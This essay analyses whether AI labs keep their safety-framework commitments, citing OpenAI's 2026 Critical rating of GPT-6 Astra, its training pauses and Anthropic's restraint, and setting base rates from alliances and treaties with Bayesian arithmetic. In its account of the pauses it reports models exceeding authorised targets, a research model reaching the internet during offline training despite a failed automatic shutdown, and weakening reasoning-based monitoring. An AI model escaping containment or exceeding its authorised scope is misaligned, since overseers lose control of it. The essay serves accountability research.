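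Four weeks later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company, which had earlier been unable to rule out Critical, had by then classified the model as Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and all paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

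The framework permits such a release if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI judged that they were. It reported in its release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. This is good evidence about the model's own behaviour but weak evidence about deliberate misuse by customers. Other evidence counts against OpenAI's judgement. InfoQ notes that the safety report for Astra describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, and such monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August. The release counts as "kept" because the framework leaves the judgement to OpenAI, though an outside reviewer might have judged differently.

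**The two-week pause and the held run.** On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Press reports linked these steps to the framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, mentions the Critical finding and explains that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the pause, the held run and the finding together.

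The dates make it doubtful that the finding caused the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began around 4 August, two or three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The company may already have seen worrying test results, and "two weeks" may be a round figure. But when the pause began, OpenAI had not declared a trigger that could require it. OpenAI also wrote that it wanted time to meet higher standards of monitoring, alignment and security, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

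Once the company had made its finding, the rule covered any part of the pause that affected Astra, but that part is already counted under Astra's entry. The rest of the pause was discretionary. The hold on the largest run was also discretionary, because that run had not yet produced a model that OpenAI could rate.

**The September pause.** On 20 September a research model gained access to the internet during a training task meant to run offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It permanently abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new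 one.

It isn't clear how long the wider pause lasted. In November OpenAI said it ran from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. But in the incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company wrote that it had stopped the affected run and had "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. The public learned of that decision on 25 or 26 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the news came only hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on the 25th. If OpenAI made the decision around then, the full pause lasted about six days.

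OpenAI attributed the pause to a failure in its safety case, the structured argument that a training run is safe enough to proceed. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. No published rule yet required a safety case for training. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this kind continued, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

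"Not required" is the safer code for the pause, though the existing framework arguably required at least part of it. Some of OpenAI's most capable models were presumably versions of Astra, which it had rated Critical, and a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards throughout its development. A company that finds a gap in those safeguards ought to stop until it has fixed it. But OpenAI did not give this reason for the pause, and it hasn't published a rating for the model that got out. A scorer who disagrees with the code would record a second invocation of the rule for Critical models.

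**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI disclosed in November that it had held back some models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet safety standards. EconoTimes doesn't report how long the delay lasted or which standard applied. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6.1 Astra Critical, as it did the versions before and after, its framework forbade a release until the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI kept its promise by delaying. The company may also have been applying newer internal standards.

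OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, which it released in stages in June, does not belong in the table because it shows how OpenAI responds to a government rather than to its own rules. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked for the staged release and wanted to approve access customer by customer.

### Anthropic's restraint without a trigger

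Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because it was worried about the model's skill at hacking, it gave access only to selected companies and organisations, mostly so that they could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic stated in the model's safety report that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety policy, though many people would assume it did. The policy set no threshold for hacking that could have required it. Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model for a time, but the decision didn't test any written promise.

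Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced at the end of November 2026, is similar. The company's policy had contained no commitment to pause since February, so Anthropic could hardly have been keeping one.

In August Anthropic had taken the opposite position, although it had found that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. While OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as the safeguards described in a 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was really stopping. The two labs had similar incidents within weeks of each other, and with no rule that plainly covered them, each lab decided for itself how to respond.

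### How many independent cases there are

Even journalists who followed these events closely counted them differently, though each count makes sense under some definition of a pause. In July OpenAI reported that it had suspended the long-running model. In August Forlini called the later two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. In September Condon counted the latest halt as the second in three months and dated the first to July.

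Many of the entries are related, which is a harder problem. Six of them, from the long-running model to the September pause, happened at one company within about four months. The same executives made the decisions, and from late July they did so under pressure from the press and Congress. Some entries are parts of one decision, as when OpenAI gave the same two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra, for both the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run. The September pause also follows from the earlier ones. In August OpenAI had described new controls to keep its models off the internet, and in September a model found a gap in the company's controls.

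Two of the six entries are somewhat separate from the others. OpenAI restored access to the long-running model before it discovered the Hugging Face break-in, so that suspension can't have been a reaction to the break-in. The finding about Astra came from tests of a different model, but it came less than two weeks after outside experts said publicly that OpenAI might have passed the Critical threshold. Staying silent about Astra would have been unusually risky then, so an outsider can't tell how readily OpenAI would have declared the same result in a quiet year.

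Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Six people from one household tell a pollster less than six strangers would, because people who live together tend to agree. If *n* answers each have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, the answers are unrelated, and when it is 1, any one of them determines the rest. For six cases, a ρ of 0.25 gives an effective number of 2.7, and a ρ of 0.5 gives 1.7. Nobody has measured ρ for decisions inside an AI lab, but these six are so closely linked that counting them as more than two or three independent cases would be hard to defend.

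The safeguards of 2025 are less closely linked, since three companies chose them separately, though all within a few months. The labs reached similar thresholds at about the same time because their models were improving at similar rates. This is not a problem in itself, since each lab still had to decide what to do. But after Anthropic announced its safeguards in May, OpenAI would have looked careless if it had released a comparable model without any. Its decision to add safeguards in July is therefore weaker evidence than if it had gone first.

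The next table counts the entries under four definitions. An "episode" is a group of entries that belong to the same chain of events. The three labs' 2025 safeguards count as one episode, and the entries from OpenAI's summer count as another.

| What counts as a case | Entries | Labs | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared threshold that calls for a halt in development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any declared threshold that calls for action | 6 | 3 | 4 |
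| Any pause, delay or restricted release | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in the file | 14 | 3 | 7 |

Astra is the only case that appears among both the six declared thresholds and the nine pauses. In the other five threshold cases, the lab added safeguards or made plans and went ahead. In the other eight pauses, the lab had not publicly declared that a model had met a trigger, although GPT-6.1 Astra may turn out to be an exception. The dramatic pauses of 2026 are therefore mostly evidence about restraint, while the evidence about written promises comes mostly from quieter decisions to switch on safeguards.

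Mixing the two makes a real difference to a score. OpenAI's four declared thresholds created six duties that a scorer can code: safeguards for ChatGPT agent, safeguards against misuse and against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, the halt and the release for Astra, and security for GPT-6.2 Astra. With half a point for each duty partly kept, the strict score is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The lenient reading drops the disputed duty and gives 5 out of 5. If the scorer also counts OpenAI's six other pauses as promises kept, the strict score rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, although the company has not kept any additional promise.

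Promises to add safeguards also differ from promises to halt development. Five of the six declared thresholds tested whether a lab would put safeguards or plans in place, usually ones it had been preparing for months. OpenAI's promise to halt development has been tested once, and OpenAI kept it only in part. Anthropic's has not been tested, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before declaring any threshold that would have required a pause.

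## Choosing a starting estimate from other records of kept promises

With so few tested promises, an outsider's conclusion about a lab depends mostly on their starting estimate. Calder's short delay, with its likelihood ratio of 1.5, raised a prior from 25% to 33%. It would have raised a prior from 75% to 82%, so two outsiders with these priors would still disagree after seeing it.

A starting estimate can come from a reference class, a larger set of similar promises whose outcomes someone has counted. No set closely resembles the labs' promises, but military alliances are the most similar in structure, and earlier AI pledges involve many of the same companies. Treaties and industry codes are useful because their parties, like the labs, choose what to promise.

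### Military alliances

In a defence pact, a state promises to help if someone attacks its ally. Such attacks are rare, and keeping the promise can bring very heavy losses. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reviews how political scientists have measured how often states keep these promises. Sabrosky (1980) found that states joined their allies in the fighting in 27% of cases in wars between 1816 and 1965. Siverson and King found a rate of 23% in a similar study.

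Twenty years later, Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what the states had promised. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not oblige anyone to fight. When Leeds and her colleagues counted only the cases where a treaty applied, and compared what each state did with what it had promised, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time. Their data ended in the mid-1940s.

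The rate can rise this far without any state behaving differently. In an invented example, an ally joins the fighting in 27 of 100 wars. The treaty didn't cover 40 of the others. In another 18, the ally had promised only to stay neutral, and it did. The ally therefore kept its word in 45 of the 60 wars the treaty covered, or 75%.

Real cases can be hard to classify. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, the United States and Pakistan both belonged to a Southeast Asian defence treaty, but the United States had limited its obligation under it to communist aggression. However, Storm reads a separate 1959 agreement between the two countries as a US commitment to defend Pakistan, which a scorer who checked only the treaty would miss.

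Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used much the same method but included wars up to 2003, and found much lower rates of 50% for all alliances and 41% for defence pacts. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 since. She also cites a rate of 14%, which matches six promises kept out of the later 43. That would leave 36 kept out of the earlier 59, or 61%.

States may not have become as unreliable as that drop suggests. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having helped only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. By this rule, the United States counts as having failed its allies every time it was tested between 1945 and 2003. One of those tests came in 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys, but the United States did not enter the war. Another was the 1969 war between El Salvador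 and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Post-war treaties are also vaguer. Almost all of America's bilateral defence pacts require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which might not mean fighting.

Aggressors also choose whom to attack, and they may prefer countries whose allies look unlikely to help. A pact that deters every attack is never counted, however reliable it is. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the defence pacts active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards, so the rate of kept promises after 1945 may come from an unusually weak group of pacts. Selection can also make a state look more reliable than it is. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to live in peaceful surroundings, where they rarely have to act on their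 commitments.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data to produce several new estimates in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*. They conclude that over two centuries states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 were linked in much the same way.

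Two-thirds is the best single estimate of how often states keep their alliance promises. The early estimates of about a quarter aren't a reason to lower this figure, because they were based on counting states as unreliable when they failed to do things they had never promised.

### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law reported that states comply with most of their treaties, even without enforcement. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign.

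They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn little from the count about the effect of the cuts.

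Downs and his colleagues use "depth" as the equivalent of difficulty for treaties, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many treaties with good compliance are shallow. For example, in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it.

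Downs and his colleagues also use a simple model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Each would gain in the short run by cheating, so the agreement lasts only if cheating is punished by a long enough return to high tariffs. For a cut of 5%, two periods of punishment are enough. But as the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, and with the values they chose, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

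The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s required much more of its members, and they broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they required deep cuts with little enforcement and the superpowers complied. Downs and his colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties.

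Even when a treaty contains a substantive obligation, the states that sign it may be those that already intended to comply. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, adjusted for the conditions that led countries to sign and estimated the effect at 13 percentage points.

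Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied by comparing new signatories with non-signatories that were similar in such things as past restrictions, income and openness to foreign capital. Most non-signatories were useless for this comparison because their estimated chance of signing in the period studied averaged 2%, compared with 43% for the signatories. Among the well-matched countries, signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points easily includes von Stein's estimate.

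Matching can't adjust for a difference that nobody has measured, such as a government's private determination to open its economy. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a method designed to allow for such differences. They found that Article VIII attracted countries already inclined to comply and also constrained them, though the effect was weaker but longer-lasting than Simmons had first estimated.

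These effects are differences between groups, so they can't serve as starting estimates of reliability. But they show that a promise may account for little of a high compliance rate. On the smallest estimates Simmons and Hopkins discuss, a country one year past its last restriction had an 11% chance of restricting again if it had signed and a 24% chance if it had not. So signatories complied 89% of the time, but 76% of similar countries would have done the same without promising anything.

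A lab may keep a promise because the promise restrains it or because it already wanted to do what it promised. An outsider who only wants to predict the lab's behavior can ignore this difference until the lab's interests change. For example, a lab may promise to delay risky releases when it has little to lose by waiting, then gain a lead that it could lose by waiting. If the promise only reflected what the lab already wanted, it will then do little to prevent a risky release.

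### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the deadly 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, damaged its reputation. Members of its trade association promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. Nash observes that trade associations adopt such codes in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Frontier AI companies faced similar concerns when they wrote their frameworks.

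At first, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies over time. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies can behave opportunistically even inside a powerful industry programme, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

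Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An observer who looked only at the members would therefore have seen progress and might have credited the codes. The study is informative because it compares members with non-members, though it can't rule out that members faced harder problems to begin with. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the dangers of such programmes. A company with a poor record may have the most to gain from joining, since membership can improve its image.

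By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. AI labs face plenty of pressure from campaigners and some regulation, but few outside checks on whether they follow their frameworks.

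King and Lenox didn't measure how often companies kept a promise when a trigger occurred, so their study gives no percentage to start from. But if a lab can break its promise without penalty, the study is a reason to lower an estimate taken from alliances.

### What the White House scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* seems like an obvious source for a starting estimate, because it covers AI companies' safety promises. Wang and three colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, the original fifteen and Apple, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in the paper itself. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

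A company earned a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator required. Wang and her colleagues excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

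Scores on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaged 17%, and eleven companies got nothing. (One passage in the paper gives 23%, but that can't be right, since none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three points.) Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether security is poor or companies don't want to describe their defences to potential thieves.

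Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those whose models produce neither received the points automatically. Wang and her colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined that step. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

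The rubric works best where the duty is to publish something. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, and a reader can check that they did. For other duties, the score reflects both how well a company behaves and how much it writes about its behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may be more conscientious, but they may also just publish more.

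The scorers had to interpret vague promises too. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI's 83% doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that it would halt development when its framework requires it, because none of the 30 indicators tests whether a company will give up something valuable when a warning sign appears.

### Whether past conduct predicts future conduct

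Using any of these records means assuming that parties' past behavior is a guide to their future behavior. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much leaders rely on that assumption.

Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. An ally that stands firm gets little credit because its partners think the situation forced it to. If the public judges labs in the same way, a lab will find it hard to earn a reputation for reliability by keeping promises, but can easily earn one for unreliability by breaking them.

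In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He found that they considered whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with statistics on many disputes, finding that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges afterwards. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also pointed out that studying only crises can make reputation seem unimportant. If a state's reputation for firmness prevents most challenges, the crises that still happen will be ones in which that reputation had already failed to deter the opponent.

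The evidence from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo is stronger on whether past actions affect how others behave. But challengers could respond to a state's record and still be wrong about what it will do, so this evidence doesn't directly show that past conduct predicts future conduct. People also don't always want a promise kept. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that when the United States abandons one ally, others may welcome it if they feared that the conflict would spread. States also sometimes sign pacts with partners they know to be unreliable, which *International reputation and alliance portfolios* tries to explain. Customers and governments that keep working with a lab may likewise have reasons other than trust.

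Press's argument is still useful for judging a lab. What the lab stands to lose now should count for a lot, and its past conduct should count most in cases where it faced a similar choice. A starting estimate should therefore come from promises made by people with similar incentives, even if those people have nothing to do with AI.

### Three starting estimates for a lab

By that standard, alliances are the most useful class, but they differ from lab commitments in several ways. A lab's promise is easier to avoid, because the lab usually discovers the trigger in its own tests and can decide not to declare it, whereas an invasion is public and the victim asks for help. On the other hand, holding back a model is a much smaller sacrifice than fighting a war. Aggressors also pick out the promises most likely to fail, which may lower the alliance figures. This selection has no close equivalent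 for labs, whose triggers come mainly from advances in their models.

It is also a warning sign if whoever made the promise has changed since making it. According to *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), states are more likely to break an alliance if their power or how they make policy has changed since they signed it, and major powers break more alliances than minor ones. The leading AI labs have grown enormously since 2023, and some have changed how they are governed.

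The estimates below are for reliability, so they assume that the promise is still in force. No formula produces them from the historical rates.

A low starting estimate of **25%** suits a promise to halt development or give up a major release when rivals are close behind, the wording is vague and nobody outside the lab can check. Defence pacts after 1945 were kept 14% of the time, but strict scoring and the selection of weak alliances probably made that figure too low, so 25% is more reasonable. Responsible Care is another reason for caution, because its members also faced no explicit penalty.

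**The middle estimate is 50%.** It suits a clearly worded promise that would be a substantial burden to keep, such as one requiring a delay of several months. It adjusts the two-thirds rate for alliances downward because the lab can avoid declaring that the trigger has been met and faces weak penalties. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's overall rate is also 50%, but the match is partly luck because their rate combines very different kinds of alliance.

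**A high starting estimate of 75%** suits a specific promise that requires little beyond what the lab was already preparing to do, such as switching on filters it has spent months building. Leeds and her colleagues found about this rate when they judged states only by what those states had promised, and Downs and his colleagues give a reason to expect good compliance with undemanding promises. An outsider could start higher for a very easy promise, but keeping it would be weak evidence about the lab.

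To use these figures in Bayes' rule, an outsider has to turn them into a prior probability that the commitment is robust. Suppose that, at the cost in question, a lab with a robust commitment would act with probability 0.9 and a lab with an opportunistic one with probability 0.2. If *p* is the prior probability of "robust", the starting estimate is an average of the two:

starting estimate = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

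Solving for *p* gives (starting estimate − 0.2) / 0.7.

| Starting estimate of reliability | Prior probability that the commitment is robust |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% |

The 7% prior depends heavily on the assumption that an opportunistic lab would keep a promise this demanding with probability 0.2. If it would never do so, a starting estimate of 25% corresponds to a prior of 28%. For a promise easy enough that an opportunistic lab would keep it with probability 0.7, a starting estimate of 75% corresponds to a prior of only 25%. An outsider can therefore expect a lab to keep an easy promise while still doubting that its commitment is robust.

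## What three or four cases can show

Suppose three of Calder's models have failed the pathogen test, and Calder delayed the release every time. Assume also that outsiders know of every case and that each delay was equally costly. Neither assumption is true of real labs, but both simplify the arithmetic. A lab that kept its promises only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of keeping them in all three cases, so Calder's record isn't enough to conclude that it will always keep its promise.

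### Laplace's rule of succession

Statisticians often use the beta-binomial model for this kind of problem. It treats each trigger as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "kept" with a fixed probability. That probability is Calder's reliability, which outsiders don't know. They describe their uncertainty about it with a curve from 0 to 1 that is higher over the values they find more plausible. Beta distributions are a convenient family of such curves, each shaped by two numbers, *a* and *b*.

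These two numbers work like imaginary earlier cases, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An outsider who starts with Beta(*a*, *b*) holds the view of someone who has already seen Calder keep *a* promises and break *b*. They then add the real cases to the imaginary ones:

estimated reliability = (*a* + kept) / (*a* + *b* + total)

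The simplest choice is Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which makes every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The formula then becomes (kept + 1) / (total + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 1770s. For Calder it gives 4/5, or 0.80.

The rule has a short proof that needs no calculus. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and drop a point on it at random to stand for Calder's reliability. For each trigger, drop another point at random, and count the promise as kept if the new point lands to the left of the reliability point. If the reliability is 0.7, this happens 70% of the time. After three kept promises, the line has four points, with the reliability point furthest to the right, and they divide the line into five gaps.

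The point for the next trigger is equally likely to land in any of the five gaps, because every left-to-right order of five random points is equally likely. This holds even though the gaps differ in length, since we don't know in advance which will be longest. Four of the five gaps lie to the left of the reliability point, so the chance that Calder keeps its next promise is 4/5. For any other record, there are total + 2 gaps, and kept + 1 of them lie to the left. *An Elegant Proof of Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar idea with points on a circle.

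A forecast for several cases is much less encouraging. The chance that Calder keeps its next three promises is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 4/7, or 0.57. (The factors rise because each further success would raise the estimate of Calder's reliability.) The outsider can also be 95% sure that Calder's reliability is above 0.47. So three kept promises out of three are quite compatible with a lab that breaks half its promises.

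If Calder then breaks its promise in a fourth case, the estimate drops from 0.80 to 4/6, or 0.67, whereas keeping it would raise the estimate only to 0.83. A breach moves the estimate further because it is the more surprising result after three successes.

The usual formula for error bars fails on a perfect record. It takes the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases, so when *p* is 1 the result is zero. Calder's reliability would then be 100%, with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this can happen when people test AI models on small sets of questions, though perhaps only rarely. They simulated tests with as few as three questions and recommend either the uniform-prior calculation above or the Wilson interval (1927).

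The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, doesn't help either, because every resample of three kept promises consists of three kept promises. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that even with 15 cases, bootstrap intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 69% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time.

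### How much the starting estimate still matters

The uniform prior has a mean of 50%, which matches the middle starting estimate. Outsiders who prefer the low or high estimate can use Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 25%, or Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 75%.

| Starting estimate | Estimate after three kept | Reliability exceeds this with 95% probability | Chance that the next three are all kept | Estimate if Calder breaks the fourth |
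|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

After three kept promises, the sceptic's and optimist's estimates are closer but still 29 points apart. The sceptic thinks Calder is slightly more likely than not to keep its next promise. If Calder breaks that fourth promise, the optimist's estimate returns to 75%, because three kept out of four is the rate they expected.

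The weight of a prior matters as well as its mean. Beta(5, 15) also has a mean of 25%, but it counts as twenty imaginary cases where Beta(1, 3) counts as four, and three kept promises would raise it only to 35%. The records of military alliances contain more than a hundred tests of defence pacts, but they should count for far fewer than a hundred cases about a lab, because nobody knows how well the behaviour of allied states predicts that of AI labs. Giving the prior the weight of four cases is a guess, but a defensible one.

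Statisticians have proposed several priors meant to contain no information, but Winkler and colleagues show that these give very different estimates when a record contains no failures. For three kept promises, the uniform prior gives 80% and another standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 87.5%. As *a* and *b* both shrink towards zero, the estimate approaches 100%.

The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it assumes, before any evidence, that a reliability below 10% is as likely as one above 90%. In *The Rule of Succession* (1989), a history of the subject, Zabell traces nearly two centuries of attacks on assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance. He concludes that possibilities are equally probable only when we judge them to be so. Outsiders know a fair amount about AI labs, and it would be odd to ignore that knowledge in order to look objective.

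Another objection to the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule is that it assigns zero probability to Calder keeping its promise every time, forever, however long its record. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) work through in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. He gave "always" a starting probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all reliabilities. A run of *n* successes is then *n* + 1 times more probable if "always" is true than if it is false. After three successes the ratio is 4, which raises the probability of "always" from 50% to 80% and the chance that Calder keeps its promise the next time to 96%.

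Haldane's initial probability for "always" makes sense for a mathematical law but is far too high for a company, as Karnofsky's doubts about unilateral pauses suggest. If an outsider starts with a probability of 10%, three successes raise it to only 31%. A single breach reduces it to zero, whatever the initial probability.

### How long an unbroken record would have to be

Classical statistics can put a lower bound on Calder's reliability without using a prior. The bound is the reliability below which a record as good as Calder's would have less than a 5% chance, the conventional threshold. A lab with reliability *r* keeps three promises in a row with probability *r*³, which equals 5% when *r* is 0.37, so Calder's 95% lower bound is 0.37. The uniform prior gives a higher bound, 0.47, because it has the same effect here as one extra kept promise.

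The same calculation shows how many promises Calder would have to keep in a row before outsiders could be 95% confident of a given reliability.

| Reliability of at least | Promises kept in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

One breach would raise the number of cases needed to show 90% reliability from 29 to 46. OpenAI declared four thresholds crossed between July 2025 and November 2026, or about three a year. At that rate, it would need almost ten years without a breach to show 90% reliability.

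Doctors have a shortcut for these sums, known as the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, using the example of a dye for X-ray scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The new dye's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times that of the old one.

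Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons who reported keyhole operations with no major injury to a blood vessel. The upper limit on the true injury rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

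The shortcut works only for more than about 30 cases. For Calder's three, it gives a maximum failure rate of 3/3, or 100%, which rules nothing out. The exact figure is 63%.

A lower bound is also the wrong number for most decisions. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three gives the worst case that fits the data, when people usually want the best estimate. They add that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such figures. An outsider who multiplied lower bounds for the chance that Calder's promise survives, that Calder declares the trigger and that it then acts would get a very low number that nobody had reason to believe.

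A pessimistic estimate of one number can make another risk look too low. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's pessimistic estimate of the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues use this case to argue for candid estimates rather than conservative ones. For Calder's next promise, that means using the mean (0.80, 0.57 or 0.86, depending on the prior) as the estimate and the lower bound to show how uncertain it is.

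Engineers reached a similar limit when they tried to prove that software is safe by running it. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a given time without failing should give it only even odds of running that long again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

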